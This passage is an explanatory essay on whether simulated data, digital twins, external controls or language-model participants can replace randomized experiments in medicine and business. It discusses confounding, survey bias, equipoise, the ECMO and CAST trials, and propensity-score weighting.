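# Can augmented or simulated data replace experiments on people when testing medical and commercial interventions?

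## What an experiment on people measures, and what could stand in for it

A randomized experiment is the standard way to find out whether an intervention works. The intervention can be a drug, a medical device, a marketing message, a price or a change to an app. The experimenter randomly chooses who gets it, then compares how the two groups fared. Doctors call this a randomized trial and companies call it an A/B test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to require randomized experiments as part of drug approval, and large technology firms now run hundreds of thousands of them a year, according to Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*.

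Experiments in medicine are slow and expensive. Late-stage drug trials often cost more than $500 million and take years (Ruhrberg Estévez, Peck and colleagues, 2026, *Causal inference and digital twins*). So researchers and companies have started to get some of their evidence from the records of past patients, computer models of the body, logs of what customers did, and language models that answer questions as if they were customers. All of these are stand-in data, which here means any data used in place of outcomes that an experiment on people would have measured. How well stand-in data can replace an experiment depends on what the experiment was measuring.

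### The outcome nobody sees

The effect of a drug on a patient's health after one year is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her health if she takes the drug and Y(0) is her health if she does not. Nobody can observe this difference, because she lives through the year only once, with the drug or without it. The outcome under the option she did not get is her counterfactual outcome. The statistician Paul Holland called the impossibility of observing both outcomes the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference.

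*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) describes two ways around this problem. One, which Holland calls the scientific solution, is to assume that things stay the same. If I flick a switch and the light comes on, I believe it would have stayed off had I left the switch alone, but only because I assume the light was not going on and off by itself. Laboratories rely on this kind of assumption. A computer model of a patient does too, since it assumes that regularities seen in other people, or in the same person earlier, will still hold.

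The other way is to give up on the individual and ask about the average over a population. This is the treatment effect:

E[Y(1) − Y(0)] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)]

E stands for the average over everyone in the population. Researchers can estimate the two averages on the right-hand side from different patients, some who take the drug and others who don't. But the difference between these averages can hide how the drug affects individual patients. If the drug helps half the patients and harms the other half equally, the treatment effect is zero.

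*A Survey of Causal Inference Frameworks* (2022) explains that statisticians treat estimating an intervention's effect as a missing-data problem, because at least one of each person's two outcomes, with and without the intervention, is missing. This makes it appealing to predict the missing outcomes with a model.

### What random assignment does

Suppose a drug saves every patient exactly one sick day a year. The numbers below are invented, and no real observer could see both columns of outcomes.

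| Patient | Sick days without the drug, Y(0) | Sick days with the drug, Y(1) | Chooses the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | yes |
| B | 4 | 3 | yes |
| C | 10 | 9 | no |
| D | 12 | 11 | no |
| Average | 7 | 6 | |

A and B are healthier to begin with, and they also tend to take a new drug when a doctor offers it. A researcher who compares takers with non-takers finds averages of 2 and 11 sick days and concludes that the drug saves 9 days. But A and B would have averaged 3 sick days without the drug, so it saved them only 1 day, and the other 8 days are a difference between the groups that existed anyway. Statisticians call this confounding, which happens when a third factor, here prior health, affects both who gets the intervention and how they fare.

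Now let chance pick two of the four. There are six possible draws.

| Who gets the drug | Average with | Average without | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 2 | 11 | −9 |
| A, C | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| A, D | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| B, C | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| B, D | 7 | 6 | +1 |
| C, D | 10 | 3 | +7 |

The six apparent effects average to −1, the true effect, and nobody needed to know who was healthy or why. The average would be the same if the difference between A and D came from age, money, a gene, or a habit that no doctor recorded. This is what people mean when they say that randomization deals with both known and unknown causes.

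They are wrong when they mean more than that. Only two of the six draws give groups with equal prior health, and one draw reproduces the self-selection error exactly. The philosopher John Worrall disputed in 2002 that randomization controls for every confounder, and the argument over what "balance" means has continued since, as Maziarz recounts in *History and Philosophy of the Life Sciences*. The defensible claim is that randomization does not bias the result in either direction, and that its likely error can be calculated and shrinks as the groups grow. With 4,000 patients in the same mix as the four above, half of them on the drug, the typical chance error falls to about 0.13 of a day, but if those patients choose for themselves whether to take the drug, the estimate is still −9 days.

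A real version of this table comes from the University of Illinois. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif (2019) enrolled 4,834 employees and randomly offered 3,300 of them a wellness program with a health screening, a questionnaire and classes. Slightly more than half of those offered it took part. In the year before the program started, eventual participants had spent $1,384 less on medical care than non-participants. Comparing participants with non-participants, as earlier studies had done, suggested that the program cut medical spending by $137 a month. The randomized comparison showed an increase of $18 a month, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

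The team also adjusted the naive comparison for many things they knew about each employee beforehand, but the apparent saving fell only to $104 a month. The matching randomized estimate was an increase of $52, again indistinguishable from zero, and its 99 percent confidence interval excluded the $104 saving. Most of the error therefore remained after careful adjustment with good data. A second randomized trial of a wellness program, at the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, also found no effect on health care spending, according to *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs*, a policy summary from J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized evaluations.

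### Identification by design and by assumption

Statisticians say that an effect is identified when an unlimited supply of a given kind of data would be enough to determine it. A randomized experiment identifies the effect of a treatment because the experimenter assigns the treatment by coin toss, so she knows that the assignment has nothing to do with anyone's Y(1) or Y(0). She needs no theory of how the disease progresses. *Design-Based Inference under Random Potential Outcomes* (2025) shows formally that the randomization itself identifies the effect, without a probability model of the outcome. We call this identification by design.

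Everyone else has to assume something. The usual assumption is that among people who are alike in their recorded characteristics X, who got the intervention is unrelated to how they would have fared with it or without it. In symbols, where W is 1 for people who got the intervention and 0 for the rest:

W ⊥ (Y(1), Y(0)) | X

The Illinois team's adjusted estimate of $104 rested on this assumption, which was false. The team knew that only because it had also run the experiment. No one can check the assumption from the data alone, because that would require the missing outcomes, and Cinelli and colleagues describe such assumptions as untestable by nature. We call this approach identification by assumption.

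Evidence from outside randomized experiments on people can still be useful. Doctors learned that smoking causes lung cancer from many kinds of evidence that supported the same conclusion, over the objections of Ronald Fisher, the statistician who did most to establish randomization.

Randomized experiments also rely on assumptions. They ordinarily assume that treating one person doesn't affect the others, which fails for vaccines and online marketplaces. On a site like Airbnb, extra information about some properties can pull bookings away from the others, so the comparison exaggerates the gain from providing the information for every property. Randomization identifies the effect only for the people in the experiment. Trials typically exclude more than 75 percent of patients, according to a count that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues cite. Applying a trial's result to the excluded patients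 requires further assumptions.

### Bias and imprecision

An estimate can be wrong because of imprecision or bias. Imprecision is random error that comes from studying too few people, and more data reduces it. Bias is error that remains however many people a study includes.

In spring 2021, a survey that Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group ran through Facebook collected about 250,000 responses a week on vaccination, according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). By the end of May, it estimated uptake among US adults at 70 percent, but the true figure from official records was 53 percent, as Harvard (2021) reported. The survey was off by 17 percentage points, although the margin of error from sampling alone is about 0.2 points with that many responses.

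The two errors can be compared because the expected squared error of an estimate equals its bias squared plus its variance. Here the bias squared is 0.17², or about 0.029. The variance for a simple random sample of n people is about 0.25/n, which is 0.000001 for 250,000 responses and roughly 0.028 for nine. So a random sample of nine or ten people would have been about as accurate as the survey of 250,000. The survey's critics also arrived at ten, a figure they discuss in *Unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog. Doubling the size of the survey would have halved its already negligible variance without reducing the 17-point bias.

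The statistician Xiao-Li Meng calls this the big data paradox. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) quotes Meng's summary: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped build the survey, replied in *Big data, big problems* that the critique applies only to estimating a level for the whole population, and that the survey did well at the tasks they had built it for. The reply matters for experiments because a treatment effect is a difference between two levels, so an error that affects both arms equally cancels when one level is subtracted from the other. But if the treated outcomes come from real patients and the untreated ones from a model, all of the model's error goes into the estimated effect.

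Stand-ins make the paradox worse, since another million simulated customers cost very little. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025), which uses language models in place of people in economic experiments, warns that ordinary formulas would give a vanishingly small confidence interval for samples that large. It instead reruns the whole procedure 20 times, including the step that corrects the model against human data, and calculates the interval from the spread of the results. This interval reflects how much the correction varies between runs, but not whether the correction has the right form.

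### The kinds of stand-in data

Some stand-ins use data from real people. External controls are patients from outside a trial, either from an earlier period or from another place, who serve as its comparison group. Their outcomes are real, but they may not resemble the people in the trial closely enough. Logged user behavior records what customers did under whichever version of a product they happened to see. Analysts use it to estimate what the same customers would have done under another version.

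The remaining substitutes come from models. A digital twin forecasts a real person's outcomes from that person's own data, most often how a trial participant would have fared without the new treatment. Behavioral scientists also use the term for a language model given someone's interviews and past survey answers (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026, *This human study did not involve human subjects*).

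An in-silico trial simulates a whole trial on virtual patients, using equations for the body, the disease and the treatment. This type of modeling starts from known biological processes, and regulators have accepted it for decades, according to Pasculli, Virgolin and colleagues (2025) in *Synthetic Data in Healthcare and Drug Development*.

Generated patient records are rows of data produced by a machine-learning model that has learned the statistical patterns of real records. No row belongs to an actual person. The records can look realistic and still distort the treatment effect. *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference* (2026) argues that this happens because the models learn to reproduce the outcomes people had, while the treatment effect depends on how those outcomes differ from the ones the same people would have had under a different treatment.

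Simulated participants are language models that answer or act as a described person would. The researcher typically gives the model an age, sex, education level and scenario, and records its response.

The phrase "synthetic control arm" has two meanings in the medical literature. Some papers use it for real patients from outside the trial. Others, such as *Role of health digital twins in oncology drug development*, use it for outcomes that digital twins generate. Pasculli and colleagues found both uses in their literature review and would reserve "synthetic" for data that a model produced.

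### Four jobs

How a stand-in is used matters more than what kind of data it is. It can screen ideas before an experiment. A company might test forty slogans on simulated customers and then the best three on real ones, or a drug firm might compute which doses look toxic before giving them to anyone. If the simulation is poor, the company wastes an experiment or drops a good slogan, but it still relies on a real experiment to decide what works. Hullman and colleagues call this approach "simulate-then-validate" when it is used to study behavior.

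A model's forecasts can also reduce the number of people an experiment needs to reach a given precision. Researchers still randomly assign real people to two arms, and the forecasts account for some of the differences among them. If this is done properly, the estimated effect still rests on random assignment, and bad forecasts make it less precise without biasing it.

Replacing the control arm, the people who do not get the new intervention, is a much bigger step than sharpening. Every participant gets the new treatment, and the outcomes without it come from past patients or digital twins. Randomization no longer makes the two groups comparable, so identifying the effect depends on assuming that they are. Mixed designs, which fall between sharpening and full replacement, keep some real controls and add virtual ones.

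Last, a stand-in can replace the entire experiment. Nobody gets the intervention, and the model supplies both Y(1) and Y(0). For a new drug, Y(1) is the harder one to predict because no one has taken the drug yet. In behavioral research, the usual justification is that the model matched human results in a related study. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a match cannot rule out systematic bias in the new study, even under optimistic conditions.

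Much of the disagreement about stand-in data arises because people often use "replace" for all four jobs. *Revolutionizing Clinical Trials* (van der Schaar, Peck and colleagues, 2025), a manifesto by academics, drug companies and consultants, moves within a few pages from simulating how patients might react to different doses, to partly virtual control groups, to the suggestion that digital twins could make the second of the two large trials behind a drug approval "obsolete". A reader who accepts the first idea can easily end up accepting the last. A year later, largely the same group published the roadmap by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues, which separates the design of a trial, its conduct and the final confirmation of a drug's effect. It gives digital twins only a narrow role in confirmation, as support for the design and as a carefully justified supplement to real controls, and it notes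 that regulators are still evaluating control arms with no real patients.

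## The ethical argument for replacing experiments, premise by premise

Stand-in data would be useful even if its only advantage were price. Some researchers make a stronger claim: where stand-in data works, it is wrong to run the experiment. The argument goes like this:

1. An experiment exposes some of the people in it to risk, or withholds something that might have helped them.
2. This is acceptable only if the knowledge matters and researchers cannot get it any other way.
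3. Stand-in data can supply the knowledge.
4. So wherever stand-in data can supply it, the experiment is wrong.

Premise 2 comes from the written codes of research ethics. *The Nuremberg Code* (1949) grew out of the trial of doctors who had experimented on prisoners in Nazi concentration camps. Its second principle permits only experiments whose results are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study". *The Belmont Report*, a statement of principles published by the US health department (HHS), requires reviewers to ask whether a study needs human subjects at all. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki*, last revised in 2024, has no clause as direct as the Nuremberg one. It permits research on people only if the objective is important enough to outweigh the risks, and the 2024 text adds that a study's design should avoid research waste.

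A European treaty comes closest to the modern argument. The Council of Europe's protocol on biomedical research allows research on people only if no alternative of comparable effectiveness exists. The *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol to the Convention on Human Rights* (2005) lists computer modelling and research on animals as such alternatives. It defines "comparable effectiveness" in terms of the research results, and allows researchers to pass over an alternative only if using it would be clearly unreasonable. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but it put models that give comparable results ahead of experiments on people two decades ago.

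Lakhan (2025) makes the strong form of the argument in *In Silico Research Is Rewriting the Rules of Drug Development*, calling every unnecessary human or animal trial a moral failure and predicting that within a decade a company that fails to use simulation may be guilty of malpractice. The claim applies only where "validated" simulations exist, and Lakhan still expects the most promising drugs to go through smaller confirmatory trials on people. Lakhan works for and holds stock in Click Therapeutics, which develops software as medical treatment.

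Most advocates ask for less than full replacement. In *Unlocking the power of computational modeling and simulation across the product lifecycle*, Frangi, Denison and colleagues (2023) argue that simulation should reduce, refine and sometimes replace human trials, but they accept that testing on people may be the best evidence in some circumstances. The white paper *Advancing in Silico Clinical Trials for Regulatory Adoption and Innovation* (2025) likewise refers to "partially replacing" trials. The moderate and strong forms of the argument share premise 3 but differ over how often it is true.

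### Are the people in a trial worse off?

Some experiments clearly fit premise 1. Healthy volunteers who take the first doses of a new drug accept a risk with no medical benefit to themselves. In the Tuskegee study, researchers observed the course of syphilis in poor black men and, to avoid interrupting the project, withheld effective treatment long after it had become generally available.

An ordinary randomized trial is a harder case, because half the patients get the new drug and half get the standard one. If nobody knows which drug is better, a state ethicists call equipoise, there is no way to say which patients are getting the worse treatment. In Charles Fried's original version of equipoise, according to *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the individual investigator had to be indifferent between the treatments.

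Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, showed that hardly any trial could meet that standard. Investigators usually run a trial because they have some reason to think the new treatment is better. Even if they start out indifferent, they soon come to favor one treatment as results come in. Freedman pointed out that the last pair of patients adds no more to the statistical conclusion than the first pair, so an investigator who feels obliged to stop when the evidence is nearly significant should have felt obliged to stop after the first pair.

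Freedman's alternative, clinical equipoise, puts the uncertainty in the medical community. When a trial starts, expert clinicians must honestly disagree about which treatment is better, and the trial must be designed so that a successful result can reasonably be expected to settle the disagreement. An investigator may then run the trial despite strongly preferring one treatment, and even wanting it for a family member, because equally competent colleagues prefer the other. A hunch that would not persuade those colleagues does not count as medical knowledge, so a doctor who sets it aside is not withholding good care.

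If Freedman is right, premise 1 fails for a well-run trial of this kind, because the patient gives up nothing that competent medicine would have guaranteed outside the trial. *Is the concept of clinical equipoise still relevant to research?* (Hey, London and colleagues, 2017) sets out both sides of the dispute over this idea. Hey, London and Weijer defend equipoise because it lets patients join a trial without worrying that researchers are sacrificing their interests to science.

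Rid and Miller think the equipoise requirement confuses research with care. A doctor must do what is best for the patient, but an investigator may depart from that if valuable knowledge requires it and the risk is acceptable. In a trial of stents for angina, defenders of equipoise accept an extra heart catheterization that the patient does not need, because it measures whether the artery has narrowed again. But they reject a placebo in a trial of an angina drug, because it falls short of competent care. Rid and Miller ask why the two should be treated differently if the risks are similar. They think researchers should judge the net risk of each procedure, and that some participants will be somewhat worse off.

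The necessity argument is stronger if Rid and Miller are right. Premise 1 is then true of many trials, and the risk is excused because the knowledge can't be obtained without it, so a model that gave the same knowledge would remove that excuse.

*Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* (Heynemann, Lipworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians still use equipoise to argue about late-stage trials but agree that it should not apply to first-in-human studies, where nobody could claim to be undecided between two known options. So premise 1 is strongest for early studies, for research procedures that patients don't need, and for placebos where a treatment exists. It is weakest for large late-stage comparisons, which are the most expensive trials and so the ones companies would most like to replace.

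### The A/B illusion

Many people feel that an experiment wrongs its subjects even when both options are harmless. Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist at the Geisinger health system, called this the A/B illusion. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies that tested for it, with 5,873 participants and nine topics ranging from healthcare to autonomous vehicles. In one scenario, a hospital director wants to remind doctors of the steps that prevent a deadly infection. Some participants read that the director put the steps on posters, others that the director put them on badges, and others that the director ran an experiment to compare the two. Participants tended to rate the experiment as less appropriate than either policy.

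Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, objected to the statistics in Meyer's study. Suppose that 30 percent of people can't eat dairy and a different 30 percent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert is objectionable to 30 percent, and so is a peanut dessert, but an experiment that hands out one or the other is objectionable to 60 percent, even if none of them dislike experiments. An experiment should therefore be compared with the policy each person likes least. Each of Meyer's participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the least-liked policy by pairing ratings from different people. In the seven scenarios they reanalysed, the experiment averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policy 3.44, so the aversion disappeared. They thought the other two scenarios were flawed. In the infection scenario, for example, the director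 appears to withhold a life-saving reminder for no reason, but only in the experimental version.

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, then had 1,955 people rate all three options from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5, so the experiment could be compared with each person's least-liked policy.

| Scenario | Average of the two policies | Each person's least-liked policy | The experiment | Objected to the experiment but to neither policy |
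|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety checklist | 3.99 | 3.63 | 3.33 | 27% |
| Blood pressure drugs at a walk-in clinic | 3.95 | 3.86 | 3.47 | 27% |
| Consumer genetic testing | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.17 | 27% |
| Employee retirement plans | 4.09 | 3.77 | 3.36 | 26% |
| Autonomous vehicles | 3.80 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 16% |

The experiment scored below the least-liked policy in four of the five scenarios. But while 44 percent of participants across the studies ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37 percent ranked it best. In the drug scenario, 59 percent ranked it best.

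Mažar (2023), in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*, reported experiment aversion in a direct repetition of the original study but not reliably in six altered versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, replied that the successful repetition shows the effect is real, and that the altered versions had changed too much, for instance by asking people to rate several hospitals on six measures instead of one. Vogt, Heck and colleagues (2023), in *Experiment aversion among clinicians and the public*, reported that clinicians often show the same aversion as laypeople. The safest conclusion is that a sizeable minority object to some experiments as such, and that wording affects how many do.

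That matters for premise 1 because the premise compares participants with an imagined alternative in which nobody runs any risk. In the drug scenario, patients already see whichever doctor is free, and doctors prescribe different approved drugs for reasons unrelated to evidence. Patients therefore get different drugs by accident, whereas the experiment assigns the drugs deliberately and records the results.

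People can have good reasons to object to experiments, such as a lack of consent, which is often a problem in tests on app users. But these studies suggest some caution about the appeal of replacing experiments with models. If a company simulates a new policy and then introduces it everywhere, many people will feel better because there are no experimental subjects, but everyone affected still gets a policy that nobody has tried on people.

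### When other evidence exists

As premise 2 assumes, researchers sometimes experiment on people to learn what they could have learned without doing so. Hey, London and Weijer cite a review of aprotinin, a drug that reduces bleeding during surgery. It found 64 trials, but the estimated benefit had stabilised after the first 12. The other 52 exposed thousands of patients to inferior care for little gain in knowledge. Researchers could have learned the drug's effect on bleeding by reading the existing trials more carefully, without a model. But the trials settled only that effect, and doctors argued for years afterwards about whether the drug also raised the risk of death.

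The trials of a heart-lung machine for newborns are a much harder case, because the other evidence mostly did not come from experiments. Some babies cannot get enough oxygen after birth because the blood vessels in their lungs stay constricted. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps the baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen while the lungs recover. It can cause bleeding in the brain, and surgeons usually had to tie off an artery in the neck. By the early 1980s, the surgeon Robert Bartlett and colleagues at the University of Michigan had treated dozens of newborns this way, and most had lived. Past records suggested that at least 80 percent of such babies would die on a ventilator.

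Bartlett's team wanted a randomized trial that would put as few babies as possible on the worse treatment, so they used a "play-the-winner" design. It works like drawing from an urn that starts with one ball marked ECMO and one marked conventional care. The doctors draw a ball to choose a baby's treatment and put it back. If the baby lives, they add a ball for the same treatment, and if the baby dies, they add one for the other. The first baby got ECMO and lived. The second had a one-in-three chance of getting conventional care, got it, and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and each baby who survived on ECMO added another ECMO ball. The next ten babies all got ECMO and lived.

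So the Michigan trial, published in 1985, had only one baby in its control arm. If one of the 12 babies was going to die whatever the treatment, a plain lottery would have picked that baby as the control one time in 12. Few doctors outside Michigan considered the question settled.

Doctors at two Harvard hospitals in Boston ran the second trial. They assigned babies evenly until four had died in one arm, then gave every later baby the other treatment. Four of the ten babies on conventional care died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. If the two treatments worked equally well, all four deaths would fall in the conventional arm about 5 times in 100. The next 20 babies all got ECMO, and one died. The Boston team sought consent only from parents whose babies had been assigned to ECMO, which caused a separate dispute.

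The British trial ran from 1993 to 1995. Doctors at 55 hospitals entered 185 babies, and half of them went to one of five ECMO centres. The organisers stopped the trial early because the difference in deaths was so large.

| Trial | Deaths with ECMO | Deaths with conventional care |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 1985 | 0 of 11 | 1 of 1 |
| Harvard, published 1989 | 1 of 29 | 4 of 10 |
| Britain, published 1996 | 30 of 93 (32%) | 54 of 92 (59%) |

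The statistician Richard Royall thought the earlier evidence should have been enough, and criticised the Boston doctors for randomizing babies when they already had good reason to believe that ECMO was better. By the time of the British trial, an international registry held records of thousands of newborns on ECMO, most of whom had survived. In that trial, 24 more babies died in the conventional arm than in the ECMO arm. All three trials favoured ECMO, as the old records had.

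But comparison with the old records greatly overstated the benefit. Before their trial, the Boston doctors looked up 13 earlier babies who would have qualified for it and found that 11 of them (85 percent) had died on conventional care. In the trial, only 40 percent of the babies on conventional care died. A gap that wide in that direction would arise by chance only about 4 times in 100, so either conventional care had improved or the two groups of babies differed. A doctor comparing the Boston ECMO babies with the old records would have concluded that the machine cut the risk of death by 81 percentage points. In the British trial the reduction was 26 points, among babies who were sicker on the whole and often had to travel to reach a centre.

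A benefit of 26 points is still very large, and a doctor with an ECMO machine available should have used it whichever number was right. This suggests that at least the British trial came too late to be necessary. But nobody could tell from the records how far conventional care had improved. If it had improved a little more, ECMO might have had no advantage, and the records would still have shown 11 deaths in 13. The British researchers also wanted to know whether ECMO saved babies only to leave them severely disabled, which the records could not show. They followed the survivors for years and found that it did not.

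Whether evidence "cannot be had otherwise" therefore depends on what we want to know about a treatment. The old evidence was good enough to conclude that ECMO probably saves lives, but poor for estimating how many it saves compared with current care. A health service needs that estimate to decide whether to pay for ECMO centres.

### What happens without the experiment

The main objection to the necessity argument is that it covers the harm an experiment does to its participants but not the harm done by releasing a treatment without one. If a regulator approves a drug based on a model, doctors give it to everyone who seems to need it. With no untreated group for comparison, any deaths the drug causes look like deaths from the disease. The Belmont Report likewise defends research on the grounds that it can expose accepted practices as dangerous. The World Medical Association asks researchers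 to keep evaluating even well-proven treatments.

The standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. People who have had a heart attack often get extra heartbeats, and those who get many of them are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppress the extra beats very well. The FDA approved both in the mid-1980s, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs prevented sudden death. The extra beats were a surrogate, a quick measure used in place of the outcome doctors cared about.

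The trial, which the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began in 1987, tested that belief under conditions that favoured it. Each patient first tried the drugs, and the investigators randomized only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed, giving them either that drug or a placebo. The planners were so confident that they originally planned a one-sided test, which looks only for a benefit. Some cardiologists thought it unethical to give anyone the placebo.

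After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The investigators had stopped testing those two drugs in 1989 but continued with a third, moricizine, which they still hoped would help. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial too.

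The excess death rate on the first two drugs was 4.8 percentage points over ten months, or about 37 extra deaths in the trial. At the same rate, 100,000 patients who took the drugs without any trial would have suffered about 4,800 extra deaths in that time. Probably no one would have noticed, because a death rate of about 8 percent in the year after a heart attack was unremarkable at the time. Only the comparison with the placebo group showed that it should have been less than half that.

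Premise 1 assumes that researchers know which arm is at a disadvantage. Here, some cardiologists had thought the patients on placebo were being denied treatment, but those patients did better than the treated ones.

### What premise 3 has to deliver

Someone modeling those heart drugs in 1986 would have had good data linking extra beats to sudden death and showing that the drugs suppressed extra beats. Unless they had also known how, and how often, the drugs could trigger a fatal rhythm, their virtual patients would have lived longer on the drugs. The model could have predicted every patient's heart trace correctly and still been wrong about survival.

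The same worry applies to Lakhan's best example, the claim that models could have spared patients the late trials of solanezumab and bapineuzumab. These two failed Alzheimer's drugs target amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Lakhan cites a simulation of degeneration in the visual system, which doesn't show that any model would have predicted the drugs' failures. Many researchers at the time believed that clearing amyloid would slow the disease, and a modeller who shared that belief would probably have built it into the model.

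For premise 3 to be true of a treatment, the stand-in has to predict the outcome that patients care about, including harms that its makers did not expect. It also has to predict how patients would fare without the treatment under today's care, which the old ECMO records failed to do. A bias that doesn't change the direction of the effect may be tolerable for a treatment as powerful as ECMO. But most new treatments have much smaller effects, and an error the size of the one in the Boston records would swamp them.

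A stand-in for a trial must be accurate, and the people deciding whether to skip the trial must know that it is. Freedman's second condition is that a trial must be able to settle an honest disagreement among experts, and it is reasonable to hold any replacement to the same standard. Heynemann and colleagues discuss a paradox that Spencer Hey and Jonathan Kimmelman noticed in drug development. If small early trials became very good at predicting the results of large ones, experts would be almost certain that the large trial would succeed, and it would be hard to justify randomizing anyone. Likewise, if experts have good reason to trust a model's forecast that a drug works, they are no longer in equipoise, and a randomized trial would wrong the patients in its control arm. The trial is still justified if they don't trust the forecast, because their disagreement remains. The only good reason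 to trust a model is its record on questions that experiments have also answered, and that record differs greatly from one kind of stand-in to another.

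## Patients from outside the trial as the comparison group

The oldest substitute for a control arm is a group of patients from outside the trial. The Boston doctors used one when they checked how many of 13 earlier babies had died on conventional care. Statisticians call such patients external controls, or historical controls if they come from an earlier period.

An external control gives the right answer if the outside patients did as well as the trial's patients would have done without the drug. In symbols:

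E[Y(0) | outside] = E[Y(0) | in the trial]

Groups that satisfy this equation are comparable. Researchers can compute the average on the left side from records. The right side is the average outcome the trial patients would have had without the drug, which nobody observed because they all got it. Researchers therefore can't check the equation directly. Instead, they check whether the two groups are similar on the factors they know affect the outcome.

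### How groups stop being comparable

Patients from outside a trial are hard to match to those in it. FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Design and Conduct of Externally Controlled Trials* (2023) describes ways the two groups can differ. One is that care improves over time, as it may have done for the Boston babies, and the agency warns that statistics alone can rarely correct for this.

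Diagnosis also changes over time. Doctors used to recognize some genetic disorders only when symptoms appeared, but now they can find them earlier with a genetic test. Patients in a new trial will then live longer after diagnosis than patients in the old records, even if the drug does nothing.

The most misleading errors come from choosing the wrong time to start counting deaths. Suppose a drug is useless, and that of every 100 patients whose previous treatment has failed, 20 die within a month and another 40 by the end of the year. In the outside group, counted from the day that treatment failed, 60 of 100 die. Patients in the trial wait a month for the drug, so the 20 who die early never get it and are left out of the analysis. Of the 80 who do get it, 40 die. The useless drug seems to have cut deaths from 60 percent to 50 percent. Epidemiologists call that month immortal time, because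 nobody in the treated group could have died during it.

Trials and ordinary clinics can also measure outcomes differently. A cancer trial scans tumors on a fixed schedule and measures them by fixed rules, while a clinic scans when the doctor sees a reason to. Records are more reliable for strokes and heart attacks, because these send people to the hospital whether or not they are in a study.

### Propensity scores

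Where the groups differ in ways the records do show, researchers can select or reweight the outside patients until the differences disappear. The usual tool is the propensity score, which Paul Rosenbaum and Donald Rubin introduced in 1983. It is the probability that a person with characteristics X belongs to the treated group:

e(X) = P(W = 1 | X)

To compute the propensity score for an external control, a statistician pools the trial's patients with the outside ones and fits a model that predicts which group each person came from, using characteristics such as age and disease severity but not outcomes. The statistician can then match each trial patient with an outside patient who has nearly the same score, or keep all the outside patients and give each a weight of e/(1 − e), where e is the score. The example below uses weighting with one characteristic and invented numbers.

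| | Trial patients | Outside patients | Propensity score | Weight of each outside patient | Outside patients after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe disease | 80 | 200 | 80/280 = 0.29 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Mild disease | 20 | 800 | 20/820 = 0.024 | 0.025 | 20 |

The weighted outside group now has the same mix of severe and mild patients as the trial. Suppose half of the severe outside patients and a tenth of the mild ones died within a year, while 30 percent of the trial's patients died on the new drug. Before weighting, the death rate in the outside group is 18 percent, and the drug looks harmful. After weighting, the rate is 42 percent, and the drug appears to save 12 patients in every 100.

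The score is unnecessary with one characteristic but useful with a hundred, because Rosenbaum and Rubin proved that groups with the same score have, on average, the same mix of every characteristic that went into it. The proof does not apply to characteristics left out of the score. Suppose half of the severe outside patients were too frail to travel to a trial hospital, and nobody recorded frailty. Suppose also that 80 percent of the frail patients died, compared with 20 percent of the other severe patients. The trial's severe patients were all fit enough to travel, so only 18 percent of the trial's patients would have died without the drug. The drug would therefore have killed 12 in 100 patients, even though the table above would still show it saving 12 in 100.

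Weighting also needs overlap between the trial patients and the outside patients. If a type of patient is very rare outside the trial, the few outside patients of that type get very large weights (a score of 0.99 means a weight of 99), and the comparison depends on a handful of people.

Companies and journals usually call a comparison group selected from patients outside the trial a "synthetic control arm", although the patients are real and only the selection is artificial.

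### Charles Fisher's objection

In *Synthetic Control Groups Don't Work*, Charles Fisher mainly objects that researchers who compare a hospital that gives the drug with one that does not cannot know that the patients are comparable. Likewise, those who reuse the control arm of an old trial cannot know that nothing important has changed, and those who match on propensity scores cannot know that they have included everything relevant. He argues that each method works only for a researcher with special knowledge that nobody can verify, whereas a randomized trial needs none.

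Fisher then applies the same test to AI. A generative model trained on past patients could predict how each person in a new trial would have fared in the control group, and trials could then do without a control arm. But the same problem remains, because researchers would have to know that the model generalizes perfectly from past patients to those in the trial, and they can't verify that however good the model is.

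Fisher founded and runs Unlearn.AI, which sells digital twins for use inside randomized trials, where their forecasts reduce the number of controls needed. The argument therefore suits the company's product. But it also counts against simulated control groups, which would be a much bigger product and which Unlearn spent part of 2018 trying to build before giving up on the idea.

Fisher is right about the logic, and computing power does not remove the assumption. But the assumption does not have to hold perfectly. The error it introduces is proportional to how wrong it is, and whether that error matters depends on the size of the drug's effect. An assumption can also be reasonable even if nobody can verify it, such as the assumption that the sun would have risen without a given drug.

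### When the disease is predictable

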